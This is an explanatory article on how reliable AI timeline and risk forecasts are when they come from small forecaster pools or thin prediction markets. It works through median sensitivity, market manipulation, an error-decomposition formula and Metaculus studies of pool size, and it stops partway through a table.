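# How much to trust AI forecasts set by very few participants

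## What it means for an AI forecast to rest on a few people

An AI forecast is a numerical prediction about artificial intelligence, such as the year in which machines will outperform human experts or the chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century. No accepted formula yields these numbers, so organisations ask people for their judgement and combine the answers. The combined figure, called the aggregate, may be a median, a mean or a market price. The people whose forecasts or trades enter it are called the pool. Readers usually see the aggregate without any description of the pool. Many of the best-known AI forecasts come from between three and thirty people, or from a market with a few dozen traders.

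Cost is part of the reason. Until AI programs caught up with the best human forecasters in 2026, people who wanted good forecasts had two options (Alexander 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). They could hire a team of superforecasters, who have top records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. That cost thousands of dollars and took weeks. Or they could check a prediction market or Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, and hope somebody had already posed the question there, since both cover only a small sample of topics.

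### Five people and one date

Sentinel is a small team that watches for large-scale catastrophes and publishes a weekly newsletter with probabilities from its own forecasters. It drew those forecasters from Samotsvety, a group known for its results in forecasting competitions. In the issue of 6 April 2026, they forecast when artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best human at every cognitive task, would arrive, assuming no deliberate slowdown or catastrophe came first. Sempere (2026), in *Sentinel Global Risks Watch*, put the aggregate at "2028 to 2050", with a "median of medians" of 2039. The next issue corrected the 2039 figure to 2031.

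A reader asked in the comments why the forecast had changed. Sentinel replied that 2039 was "an error/typo" and listed the medians: 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050. So five forecasters had each named the year by which they thought superintelligence had a 50% chance of having arrived, and the headline was the middle year, 2031.

The middle value is 2031. The mean is almost five years later:

(2030 + 2030 + 2031 + 2038 + 2050) / 5 = 2035.8

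The mean and the median are both legitimate summaries of the same five answers. They differ because the late answers lie much further out than the early ones, and the mean depends on those distances, while the median depends only on how many answers fall on each side. If the last forecaster had said 2100 instead of 2050, the mean would have jumped to 2045.8 and the median would have stayed at 2031. That stability is a good reason to prefer medians for dates. A stronger reason here is that at least one of the five thought superintelligence might never arrive, and "never" can't be averaged with a date.

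A median of five has its own weakness, which shows when one person leaves.

| Forecaster who drops out | Median of the other four | Mean of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two at 2030 | 2034.5 | 2037.25 |
| The one at 2031 | 2034 | 2037 |
| The one at 2038 | 2030.5 | 2035.25 |
| The one at 2050 | 2030.5 | 2032.25 |

If one of the five forecasters had been absent, for a holiday or a busy week, the headline forecast could have landed anywhere from the middle of 2030 to the middle of 2034 without anyone changing their mind, because the third and fourth answers are seven years apart. In a pool of several hundred, other people's answers would probably fill that gap, and one departure would move the median by days or weeks. With five forecasters, the median is one person's answer, so if the forecaster who said 2031 had said 2036, the headline forecast would have been 2036.

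The published range is harder to explain. It began in 2028, but the earliest of the five medians was 2030. Elsewhere in the newsletter, the range in brackets after a probability appears to run from the lowest individual forecast to the highest. In the 20 April issue, Sempere gave a 2% chance of a US civil war under certain conditions, with a range of 0.5% to 7%, and mentioned that one forecaster had given 7%. By that convention, the range for superintelligence should have been 2030 to 2050. The 2028 start doesn't match the earliest 10th percentile (the date by which a forecaster sees a one-in-ten chance) either, which was October 2027. A reader asked whether anyone had given 2028 as a median and got no answer.

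If "2028 to 2050" is a spread of medians, it measures only how far five people's central guesses differ, though a reader will probably take it for the span within which the event is likely to fall. Each of the five was also unsure of their own guess, and across the pool the individual ranges ran from 2027 to never. In the same issue, Sempere also printed 80% intervals for the end of the war between the US and Iran, and those do aim to cover the outcome.

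By November the date had moved again. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that Sentinel now expected superhuman AI in about 2028. If the pool still had five members, a median of 2028 required at least three answers of 2028 or earlier. None of the five medians listed in April was that early, so at least three answers had to be new. The headline would look the same whether three people had changed their minds in reaction to evidence or three new people had joined, which might be no more than a change of staff.

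### Polls, markets and what a price means

Sentinel's date came from a prediction poll, in which someone asks each member of the pool for a probability or a date and combines the answers by a rule such as the median. Each answer usually counts equally, however sure the member feels.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts on whether an event will happen. The standard contract pays $1 if it does and nothing if it does not. If the contract sells for 43 cents, a trader who thinks the event is 60% likely expects to profit by buying, since the contract would pay 60 cents on average, while a trader who thinks it is 30% likely expects to profit by selling. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, until nobody with money left to commit sees a profit worth taking. People then read a price of 43 cents as a probability of 43%. This price is also an aggregate of people's forecasts,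 weighted by how much they stake. Many small markets have too few traders for a buyer and a seller to turn up at the same time, so traders deal with an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and sets the price by a formula.

The reading of a price as a probability depends on the fixed payoffs of $1 and $0. Where the payoffs are guesses, so is the probability. In the April issue Sempere tried to extract the chance of escalation in the Iran war from the price of oil, then $110 a barrel. He supposed that oil would go to $150 if the war escalated and to $80 if it ended, and treated the current price as the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

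110 = p × 150 + (1 − p) × 80, so p = 30/70, or about 43%

Thousands of traders set the oil price, but the 43% also depends on two scenarios that one newsletter chose. If $180 replaces $150, the same market price gives 30%. Sempere called the calculation crude and listed outcomes that it leaves out. The first published version mistakenly gave 13% instead of 43%, and a reader caught the error. Counting the 2039, that issue had two wrong numbers. A disadvantage of small teams is that they have few people to check the sums.

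### Scoring a forecast

Whether a pool deserves trust depends partly on its track record, which forecasters mostly measure with the Brier score. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over all the questions. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

In the same week that Sentinel's forecasters gave their date for superintelligence, they gave Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, a 44% chance of winning the Hungarian election. Fidesz lost, so their Brier score was 0.44² = 0.19, slightly better than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. If Fidesz had won, their score would have been 0.56² = 0.31. Individual forecasts ranged from 35% to 60%, so the forecaster most sceptical of a Fidesz win scored 0.12 and the most confident scored 0.36. If the pool gave a 90% chance to a second event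 and it happened, that forecast would score 0.01, and the pool's average over the two questions would be 0.10.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a pool is well calibrated, about 44 in every hundred events to which it gives a 44% chance will occur. One election is not enough to establish whether a pool is well calibrated, and even a dozen provide little evidence. Calibration is also not enough on its own. A forecaster who gives every party its long-run rate of winning may be perfectly calibrated and still know nothing about the election at hand. The Brier score rewards both calibration and moving away from the base rate when there is reason to.

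A median date fits the same scheme, because a median of 2031 means a 50% probability of arrival by 2031. Sentinel's weekly questions about ships and elections build up a track record within months, but the question about superintelligence adds nothing to that record until superintelligence arrives or the date passes.

### Few people, little money, few updates

The phrase "few participants" covers several different weaknesses, and a number can suffer from one of them without the others.

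Sentinel's date rested on few people. The danger is that chance could have shaped it, through who happened to be in the pool and who was away. Asking more people reduces that danger if the new people bring their own views.

The number of traders in a market can make its price look more or less reliable than it is. If two hundred traders have staked a few dollars each, the market is thin, meaning that a small trade moves the price, and anyone with more money than the rest can set it for a while. Five well-funded traders who know the subject may produce a more reliable price. Readers need to know how much money it would take to move the price by, say, ten points, but news stories that quote market odds rarely include that.

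A forecast can also rest on a few people when most of a large pool is inactive. Suppose a hundred people answered a question about superintelligence in April 2026, with a median of 2035, and only ten came back in November. Forecasters had a good reason to return that autumn. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that many people revised their dates in response, including Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. If the ten who returned now say 2028, the median of all hundred answers hardly moves, and most of those answers are seven months old. The median of the new answers is 2028, but it rests on ten people. Metaculus displays a community prediction that compromises between the two by giving recent forecasts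 more weight in the median. No weighting rule can supply the current opinions of the other ninety, though, so the "100 forecasters" beside such a number describes past participation better than current participation.

Sentinel's small team has the advantage that its forecasters can update their answers each week, and the answers do change. On 30 March they gave a 66% chance that the US would put at least 1,000 troops into Iran before July, and a week later they gave 39%.

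### How far off, and in which direction

Simple probability accounts for part of the possible error in a forecast from five people. If Sentinel's forecasters were a random draw from a large population of similar people, and each answered independently, each had an even chance of falling before or after the population's median. The chance that all five fell before it is 1 in 32, as is the chance that all five fell after it. The range from the lowest answer to the highest, 2030 to 2050, therefore has a 30/32 chance, or 94%, of containing the population's median. The range from the second answer to the fourth, 2030 to 2038, has only a 20/32 chance, about 63%. Another five forecasters of the same kind could easily have produced a headline forecast several years later, so the difference between a 2031 from one small group and a 2034 from another means little.

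That calculation estimates how far the five people's answers may be from those of a larger crowd like them, not how far that crowd is from the truth. Averaging does not remove a bias that the whole pool shares, and the size of that bias can't be estimated from the five answers. The calculation also assumes that the forecasters are independent, which is generous for colleagues who work on one newsletter and read the same news. The issue that published Sentinel's date also reported, in the same paragraph, that the AI Futures Project, which made the *AI 2027* scenario, had just shortened its own forecasts in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

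The wording of the question can matter more than all of this. One reader objected that Sentinel's definition of superintelligence was too loose, and that their own median could be anywhere from a few years to a few centuries away depending on how it was made precise. Sentinel answered that a weekly periodical had little reason to "sweat the operationalization much". That defence is fair for a newsletter but weaker for a number that others go on to quote. Large pools have the same problem. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that a 2023 survey of AI academics produced a median of 2047 or 2116 for human-level AI, depending on the definition. That 69-year gap is more than three times the gap between Sentinel's earliest and latest forecasters.

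The headline date could be too early or too late. It assumes that nobody slows AI down and that no catastrophe intervenes, so anyone who thinks a slowdown is possible should expect superintelligence later. The two late answers in the pool also make the median earlier than the mean. But the recent record suggests that the date is too late, and this seems to be the stronger evidence. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with events over the eighteen months to October 2026 and found that almost everyone had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Sentinel's own forecast fits that pattern, since it moved three years earlier within about seven months. Superforecasters were among those who underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. In a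 pool of only five people, the choice of participants can therefore determine whether the forecast is too early or too late.

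## Three views on how far to trust a small pool

People who work with forecasts disagree about whether a pool as small as Sentinel's is a problem. Some think ten forecasters are nearly as good as a thousand. Others think a number from a handful of people, or from a market with little money in it, may be one person's opinion, and that nobody should quote it as a crowd's. A third group thinks the number of forecasters matters less than who they are and whether anyone can ever check their answers. Each group worries about a different source of error, and a short formula shows how these sources add up.

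### Ten people may be enough

The case for trusting small pools rests mostly on resolved questions. On Metaculus questions that lasted less than a year, the community prediction improved quickly as the first ten or so people joined and slowly after that. Some people who have studied that record trust ten forecasters about as much as thirty. *How and When to Listen to the Crowd* describes the same pattern in randomly drawn groups, where the first few extra people bring the largest gain.

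A much older study, Ashton and Ashton's *Aggregating Subjective Forecasts* (1985), shows the pattern more clearly. Thirteen executives, managers and salespeople at Time, Inc. had estimated how many pages of advertising *Time* magazine sold in each year from 1965 to 1978. Each person made three forecasts for every year, 42 in total, and all worked from the same five figures. Ashton and Ashton averaged the forecasts of every possible group, from one person to all thirteen. The average error was 10.5% for one person, 7.7% for groups of five, 7.3% for groups of ten and 7.2% for all thirteen. Averaging five people's forecasts therefore achieved about 85% of the improvement from averaging all thirteen.

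Manifold, a website where people bet play money on questions that users write, makes a similar case for markets. Its *Calibration* reports that the site's calibration stops improving once a market has somewhere between 10 and 20 traders, and quotes a study of small markets which concluded that "16 or more traders should be sufficient to obtain quality predictions". An earlier version, *Track Record and Accuracy*, made the stronger claim that markets with few traders work "very reliably".

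Calibration can level off while forecasts keep getting more accurate, so the twenty-first trader may still improve accuracy. Manifold acknowledges that it has not yet analysed the effect of liquidity, meaning how much people can trade without moving the price. Many of its markets have far fewer than sixteen traders or are very short-lived. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* excluded markets that lasted less than a week or had fewer than three traders, which removed about a third of the total.

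Even if sixteen honest traders are enough, one dishonest trader might spoil a small market. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Rah Price Manipulators* that the threat of manipulation should make prices better. He was answering the blogger Matt Yglesias, who feared that coal and oil companies would gladly lose money in a market on climate change if a false price helped to defeat clean-energy laws. Hanson replied that a manipulator's losses are other people's profits. Someone who pays 80 cents for a contract worth 50 cents loses 30 cents on average, and the chance to earn that money attracts people who know the subject and encourages them to find out more.

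Hanson concedes that a particular manipulator's trade can move the price, because other traders can't tell whether the buyer knows something. His claim is about the average over all the manipulators who might turn up and the directions in which they might push. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, model this mathematically, with a manipulator who wants the price close to some target. The other traders know only what the target is likely to be, so they subtract the push they expect. The unpredictable part of the push remains, and it raises the profits of anyone with real information. The more unpredictable the manipulator, the more informed trading there can be, and the more accurate the average price.

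Hanson acknowledges that this "isn't an absolute guarantee". Small markets are vulnerable because there is little money to win from a manipulator. If a manipulator has staked $300, everybody else together can win at most $300, which will not pay for much research.

### A thin number may be one person's opinion

The best-known statement of the opposite view is *Terrorism* (Stiglitz 2003), in which Stiglitz explained why he thought a futures market planned by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was absurd. The market would have covered events such as an attack by North Korea or the assassination of Yasser Arafat. The public learned of the plan in July 2003, and the administration disowned it almost at once.

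Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate in economics, had worked with Sanford Grossman on how well market prices gather scattered information. He accepted that they often do this well. A farmer knows about his own crop and a voter knows how her friends will vote, so each adds information the others lack. But Stiglitz saw "severe limitations" where a market has few participants and is easy to manipulate, or where a few participants know far more than the rest. With few traders and anonymous trading, the terrorism market could have given officials "a false sense of security or an equally dangerous false sense of alarm". Ending anonymity would not have helped, because people who knew of a planned attack would then have been reluctant to trade on it.

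Hanson and Stiglitz differ mainly over whether informed traders will take part. Hanson assumes that profit will attract them. Stiglitz doubted that they existed, and asked whether the 1,000 people DARPA planned to select could have known anything about terrorist plans that the FBI and CIA did not.

Some AI markets in early 2026 were so thin that a small bet could move the price a lot. At the end of February, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On Polymarket, where people bet real money, the chance that Anthropic would reach a valuation above $500 billion that year fell from 90% to 76%, then recovered to 83%. Commentators took the recovery as evidence that the declaration had done little damage. About two weeks later, a trader could have pushed the price in the same market from 90% to 75% with roughly $370.

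A price can also mislead when nobody is trying to manipulate it. Shortly before the declaration, the Kalshi exchange showed a 37% chance that it would happen, while Polymarket showed 22% for nearly the same question. On Kalshi, the best offers to buy and sell were so far apart that the displayed probability could jump by 20 points without anyone changing their mind, depending on which one the last trader had accepted.

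People who trust small markets answer that holding a false price costs far more than creating one, since other traders will bet against it. That is a good answer for a busy market, but a price gets corrected only if somebody is watching. A Manifold market that commentators quoted on the same affair had almost no trades for a week in March.

Correction is even harder when traders who are right can't collect their winnings. *Manifold Markets isn't very good* describes long-term markets, often about human extinction from AI, in which "a small number of very rich people have pegged the value" where they want it. These people are rich in play money, and they are almost certain to lose it. A contract that pays out only when everyone is dead is worth nothing to its owner, so a price of 20% may reflect what two or three users wanted readers to see.

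### Who is in the pool, and can anyone check their answers?

The third camp would judge a pool of three hundred forecasters by the same questions as a pool of five. In 2022 Samotsvety, the group from which Sentinel drew its forecasters, published AI forecasts from eleven of its members. The member who organised the exercise also ranked sources of forecasts about AI catastrophe by how much weight he gave them. He put individuals with good judgement who had spent a lot of time on the subject first, Samotsvety's aggregate second and an aggregate of superforecasters third, though he admitted he was biased towards his own group. He gave little weight to Metaculus, which had far more participants.

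His main reason was that the site's points system rewarded people for making shallow forecasts on many questions. He guessed that fewer than one in five of those who forecast on AI there had done as much work as it takes to read one long report on the risk. He also noted that Metaculus doesn't select participants for their track records. Readers sometimes miss this, and *Metaculus is not an aggregator of expert predictions* criticizes an article that listed the site among expert forecasts without explaining in the main text that anybody can join.

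Samotsvety's results show how much the choice of forecasters can matter. Its eleven forecasters gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) by 2100, assuming that no other catastrophe came first. The aggregate was 14% among the five who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism, a movement that worries a good deal about AI, before joining Samotsvety. Metaculus's forecast at the time for a roughly comparable risk was 2% to 2.5%. The groups seem to have held different views, so a larger sample from any one of them would not have closed these gaps.

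Choosing the right people assumes that some people are better at these questions and that their records show it. Harsher critics doubt even this. They argue that nobody has shown that a crowd can predict a new technology decades ahead, with no base rate to start from, and that a forecast of human-level AI may be no more informative than a coin toss. On this view, no one in the market has inside knowledge like that of Stiglitz's farmer, who knows about his own crop.

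The early record on Metaculus gave both groups some support. On thirteen AI questions for which forecasts existed a year before the outcome, the community prediction had an average Brier score of 0.254, slightly worse than always answering 50%. A second Metaculus aggregate, which gave more weight to forecasters with better records, scored 0.107 on the same questions. Apparently some forecasters in the pool had skill that the community prediction didn't capture. Thirteen questions are too few to be confident of that, and one year is short compared with the horizons of the forecasts people usually quote.

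No track record will show how far to trust forecasts of extinction. Forecasters on Metaculus have joked that someone who wrongly gives extinction a low probability can't lose points, because nobody will be left to score the forecast.

### The error of an average

Some algebra makes the dispute clearer. Suppose N people forecast the same quantity. If they forecast a date, each person's error is the difference between the year they give and the year the event happens. If they forecast a probability, the error is the difference between their probability and the best one anyone could have given on the available evidence. Nobody observes that best probability directly.

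Each person's error can be split into two parts. The first, b, is the pool's shared bias, which is the same for everyone. The second, e, differs from person to person and averages zero over many questions. Its variance, σ², is the average of its square, so σ is the typical size of e. Different people's values of e may still tend to go the same way, for instance because they read the same news. The error correlation, ρ, measures the strength of this tendency, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones.

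The error of the average forecast is b plus the average of the N individual parts. Squaring that average produces N terms in which a person's error multiplies itself, each worth σ² on average, and N(N − 1) terms in which it multiplies somebody else's, each worth ρσ². All of them carry a factor of 1/N²:

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N

Adding the squared bias gives the whole formula:

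expected squared error = b² + ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N

Only the last term contains N, so only that part of the error shrinks as people join. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* recounts that in 1978 the psychologist Robin Hogarth used a related model to ask how many experts are worth consulting when their opinions overlap. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on precision "tend to be remarkably low".

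The next table gives the typical error, which is the square root of the formula, when σ is 10 percentage points.

| Forecasters | Independent, no bias (ρ = 0, b = 0) | Correlated, no bias (ρ = 0.3, b = 0) | Correlated, bias of 10 points (ρ = 0.3, b = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 12.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 6.1 | 11.7 |
| 30 | 1.8 | 5.7 | 11.5 |
| No limit | 0 | 5.5 | 11.4 |

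If forecasters' errors are independent, going from five people to thirty cuts the error by more than half. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, which is not especially high, the same change reduces the error by less than one point, and the error never falls below 5.5 however many people join. An unlimited pool with this correlation is only as good as 3.3 independent forecasters. If the forecasters also share a bias of 10 points, going from five people to thirty reduces the error by half a point out of twelve. Halving the bias would reduce it much more. Five people with a bias of 5 points have a typical error of 8.3, well below that of an unlimited pool with a bias of 10.

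A few accurate forecasters can also beat many less accurate ones. If five people have individual errors of 8 points instead of 10, with the same correlation and no bias, the typical error of their average is 5.3 points. Averaging forecasters with 10-point errors can't get the error that low, no matter how many there are.

The formula describes a plain average, while Sentinel and many others publish medians. When errors are bell-shaped, the median of five forecasts is somewhat less precise than the mean. In the correlated case without bias, its typical error is 7.1 points instead of 6.6. The median's resistance to outliers matters more when errors are not bell-shaped, and such errors may be common. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examined expert panels whose answers could later be compared with the truth, and found percentage errors with outliers so extreme that their averages converged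 slowly. For pools like that, σ is hard to estimate, and the figures in the table are a rough guide.

### Checking the formula against real forecasts

The Time, Inc. forecasts provide a test of the formula. The formula matches the errors for one person and for all thirteen if averaging can't remove about 42% of one person's squared error. With that figure, it predicts the error for every group size in between.

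| Group size | Average error that Ashton and Ashton measured | Error from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.89% | 8.87% |
| 3 | 8.23% | 8.25% |
| 5 | 7.69% | 7.72% |
| 10 | 7.28% | 7.29% |

The formula fits the data closely, even though it describes squared errors and Ashton and Ashton measured absolute ones. Even an unlimited number of similar colleagues would have reduced the error only to about 6.8%. The fit can't show how much of the 42% is shared bias and how much is correlation, since neither depends on the number of forecasters. People who point to a curve that flattens after ten forecasters are therefore right that more forecasters would add little, but the curve flattens in the same way for a badly biased pool.

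The spread of answers is no better as a warning. The variance among the forecasts in a pool is, on average, (1 − ρ)σ², which leaves out bias and the error that everyone shares. Forecasters who all make the same mistake can therefore agree as closely as forecasters who are all right. In Cooke's panels, agreement among the experts did not predict how well the panel performed.

The same study at Time, Inc. also shows how much the choice of people can matter. The best group of five had an average error of 3.9% and the worst 12.6%, a far wider gap than the one between an average group of five and all thirteen. Nobody could have known the best group beforehand, but when Ashton and Ashton weighted the forecasters by an experienced executive's ranking of their likely accuracy, the error eventually fell below 6%. When they weighted by seniority instead, all thirteen together did worse than an average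 group of seven with equal weights.

### Where the three camps part

People who trust a pool of ten forecasters focus on the term that is divided by N, the number of forecasters. With ten forecasters, that term is a tenth of what it would be with one. They expect the other two terms to be small, or at least expect that adding more forecasters wouldn't reduce them.

People who distrust thin markets worry about the same term, but they doubt that N should be the number of traders. A market price weights traders by their stakes, so the sum of the squared weights replaces 1/N in the formula. Suppose one trader has put up 80% of the money and twenty others 1% each. The sum is 0.642, about the same as for 1.6 equal traders. With σ at 10 points and ρ at 0.3, the typical error is 8.7 points, compared with 5.8 if all twenty-one had staked the same amount. If the large trader is also deliberately pushing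 the price, most of that push becomes part of the bias.

Some people judge a small pool by who is in it, which affects both its bias, b, and the spread of its members' errors, σ. Careful forecasters with good records should have a smaller σ. When questions resolve often, forecasters can also notice and correct their bias. On questions about superintelligence or extinction, that feedback comes late or never, so b could be large and stay large.

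Which camp is right about AI forecasts then depends on facts that people can investigate:

- How quickly does the error fall as forecasters join? If it hardly changes after ten, there is little point in recruiting more people of the same kind.
- How much money does it take to move a market's price, and how soon do other traders move it back? A price that stays wrong for days can be one person's opinion even if a hundred people have traded.
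- How strongly do AI forecasters' errors go together? If ρ were 0.05 instead of 0.3, going from ten people to thirty would cut the typical error from 3.8 points to 2.9, and large pools would be worth having.
- Do AI forecasts miss in one direction? The widespread underestimates of recent progress look more like shared bias than bad luck in choosing a pool.
- Can anyone pick out the better forecasters in advance, on questions about AI in particular? The answer at Time, Inc. was yes for a colleague who knew them well and no for the organisation chart.

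## How accuracy changes with the number of forecasters

Metaculus is a natural place to measure how quickly error falls as forecasters join, because its pools range from two people to several hundred and many of its questions have resolved. One analyst collected 626 resolved yes-or-no questions from the site, all with horizons of less than a year, and scored the community prediction on each when a quarter of the question's life had passed. The analyst chose this early point because pools are largest at closing, when the news has often revealed the answer, so closing scores would exaggerate the benefit of a large pool.

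In a straight-line fit to the results, each doubling of the number of forecasters lowered the Brier score by 0.012. Going from 8 people to 128 takes four doublings and lowers the expected score from 0.197 to 0.149, while going from 10 to 30 lowers it by only about 0.019. For comparison, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who always says 73% scores 0.197 on average, and one who always says 82% scores 0.148. The 95% interval for the effect of a doubling ran from an improvement of 0.026 to a worsening of 0.002, so the data don't quite rule out that extra forecasters made no difference.

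| Forecasters | Questions | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2–7 | 11 | 0.196 |
| 8–11 | 14 | 0.196 |
| 12–15 | 19 | 0.180 |
| 16–22 | 64 | 0.198 |
| 23–31 | 109 | 0.174 |
| 32–45 | 173 | 0.170 |
| 46–63 | 177 | 0.168 |
| 64–90 | 144 | 0.172 |
| 91–127 | 83 | 0.133 |
| 128–181 | 31 | 0.150 |

The table's rows add up to 825 questions, not 626, and the analyst didn't explain why. Only eleven questions had fewer than eight forecasters, which is a bigger problem for anyone interested in small pools. Suppose a perfectly calibrated pool gave each of eleven events a 75% chance. Each forecast would score 0.06 if the event happened and 0.56 if it didn't. Luck alone would typically move the average score by about 0.065 in either direction, which is as large as the biggest gap between any two rows.

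### Popular questions are often easier

Forecasters choose which questions to answer, so a question with 150 forecasters may differ from a question with five in more than the size of the crowd. Another Metaculus user tested this by randomly drawing a fixed number of each question's final forecasts, as they stood just before it closed. Eight people drawn from a popular question did better than eight drawn from an unpopular one, a difference that group size can't explain.

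Popular questions had more accurate forecasts mostly because more of them had a nearly certain answer. The final forecast was below 5% or above 95% for 21% of questions with at least 8 forecasters, 41% of those with at least 128, and 49% of those with at least 256. Leaving these questions out removed almost all of the popular questions' advantage. Within a question, accuracy still rose with the number of forecasters sampled, up to about a hundred.

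Selection can also make small pools look better than they should. The analyst behind the table suggested that forecasts from small pools may be surprisingly accurate because the site's most active users, who are generally good forecasters, answer the questions that most others skip.

To avoid both problems, the analyst tracked the same questions as more people made forecasts. On 163 questions that ended with between 32 and 90 forecasters, the community prediction scored 0.236 with two forecasters, 0.232 with four, 0.197 with eight, 0.193 with sixteen and 0.179 with thirty-two. These scores are the basis for the view that ten forecasters are nearly as good as thirty. The analyst found little sign of herding, so the later forecasters don't seem to have simply copied the earlier ones.

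But more of the improvement came from the later doublings than averaging out individual errors would explain. If averaging were the only cause, the error formula implies that just over half of the improvement would have come from the first doubling, from two people to four, and about 7% from the last, from sixteen to thirty-two. The actual shares were 6% and a quarter. With 163 questions, chance may account for some of this difference. Time may account for more, because the thirty-second forecaster arrives later than the second and has seen more news. In a smaller set of 30 questions with more than 90 forecasters, the score got worse between sixteen people and thirty-two, from 0.178 to 0.193, before improving to 0.173 at ninety.

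### Drawing small pools out of large ones

*More Is Probably More* (nikos, 2023) simulated small pools by sampling from large ones. It used yes-or-no questions on Metaculus that had attracted at least 150 forecasters in the first quarter of their lifetime. For each question and pool size, nikos drew forecasters at random 5,000 times, calculated what the community prediction would have been with only those people, and averaged the Brier scores. Pool sizes are compared within each question, so differences in difficulty between questions can't distort the comparison.

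Larger pools of forecasters did better, and the gains were roughly logarithmic. Each doubling brought a similar relative improvement, so going from 100 people to 200 helped almost as much as going from 10 to 20. But nikos declined to give exact figures because they changed depending on which questions were included, and a commenter pointed out that some of the curves flattened faster than a logarithm would.

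The scores also became steadier. One random group of five forecasters could score very well and the next very badly. These swings shrank quickly as the groups got larger, and hardly changed beyond about 30 forecasters. At that size, a different 30 people from the same crowd would have scored about the same. This doesn't show that 30 people are enough for a reliable forecast, because both groups would share the crowd's bias.

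The main weakness of the method is timing. Metaculus users forecast on different days, so a random five may all have forecast weeks ago, while a random hundred almost always includes somebody who has seen the latest news. The community prediction then gives that person extra weight. Part of the apparent benefit of more forecasters therefore comes from more recent forecasts, and nikos thought the method probably overstated the gain for this reason. Occasionally, newer forecasts are less accurate. On one question, those made around 10 March were further from the truth than those made on 25 February, so adding people made the score worse.

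Some arithmetic suggests how much of the gain is left without timing. *Kairosis*, a 2024 paper on combining forecasts, reports on 650 Metaculus questions where a single forecast scored 0.179 on average and the median of all the forecasts scored 0.138. Averaging out individual differences therefore improves the score by about 0.041 in total. If people are drawn at random from a fixed crowd, a pool of N falls short of that full improvement by about 0.041/N. This is exact for a plain average and approximate for a median. The next table compares the result with the line fitted across questions at the start.

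| Going from 5 forecasters to | Gain from random draws | Gain on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| 30 | 0.007 | 0.031 |
| 100 | 0.008 | 0.052 |

The fitted line shows three to seven times as much improvement as random draws can explain. The rest most likely comes from easier questions and later news. A logarithmic curve is suspect for the same reason, because it gives the same gain each time the number of forecasters doubles. Under random drawing, going from 100 forecasters to 200 should improve accuracy only a tenth as much as going from 10 to 20.

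Small pools can be a problem even though the numbers in the middle column are small. Most of a Brier score comes from the unavoidable uncertainty of events, so even a useful improvement looks slight. The same figures imply that five randomly chosen forecasters will typically land about 9 percentage points from the full crowd's answer, ten about 6 points away and thirty about 4. A 9-point difference is large when the headline probability is 10%.

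Repeated runs of an AI program give a cleaner test because they can all be done at the same time. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one such program, found that the Brier score dropped sharply between one run and five but only modestly between five and fifteen, as we would expect if the runs were random draws. The developers chose to use ten runs per question.

Adding people to a crowd keeps improving its accuracy for longer when their errors are nearly independent. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, reports the results when Jack Soll asks his students how many dollars' worth of nickels would fit in a water bottle. One student is off by $45 on average, the average of two by $35, and the average of three by $30. The average of the whole class missed the correct answer of $69 by a dollar. Soll's rule of thumb is that going from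 one person to two helps as much as going from 10 to 50. The class had almost no shared bias, so adding guesses kept reducing the error.

Outside these studies, the relation between pool size and accuracy can disappear. nikos mentions a separate analysis that found no such relation in Metaculus tournaments, whose questions attracted considerably more forecasters than others. In nikos's own data, among questions with more than 100 forecasters, scores a quarter of the way through also didn't improve with pool size. Popular political questions may attract inexperienced forecasters who add little. The random draws can't capture this because they add people who resemble the existing pool, whereas advertising a question on social media might bring in quite different people.

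### Whether a few good forecasters can replace many

If extra people of the same kind add little after the first ten, choosing better people might help more. A Metaculus employee tested this on 1,033 yes-or-no questions with at least 50 forecasters each. For each question, the employee ranked the forecasters by the reputation they had earned before the question opened, then calculated a community prediction from only the best 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30.

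The five best forecasters never beat the rest of the crowd on average. The ten best sometimes did, on questions with smaller crowds. Groups of the best twenty or more reliably beat the rest on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, but always lost to them on questions with more than 200. The full crowd, including the best forecasters, was more accurate than the rest alone, and no selected group clearly beat it. Even removing the forecasters with the worst reputations made the community prediction slightly less accurate.

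Reputation was somewhat informative, since the forecasters with the best reputations did much better than randomly chosen groups of the same size. Metaculus's aggregate, which gave more weight to forecasters with better records and also pushed the result towards 0% or 100%, mostly beat everything else. So it helped to count good forecasters more without ignoring the others.

Psychologists had found a more encouraging result for small groups. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012), a draft of work published in 2014, compared three strategies: trusting the person with the best record, averaging a few people with good records, and averaging everybody. It used 40 sets of laboratory estimates of things like distances and prices, and about 28,000 forecasts of six US economic indicators that professional economists made six months ahead. The figures below give each strategy's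 error as a share of the average panel member's error, so lower is better.

| Whose estimates | Laboratory | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| One person, best recent record | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| One person, best long-run record | 0.75 | 0.90 |
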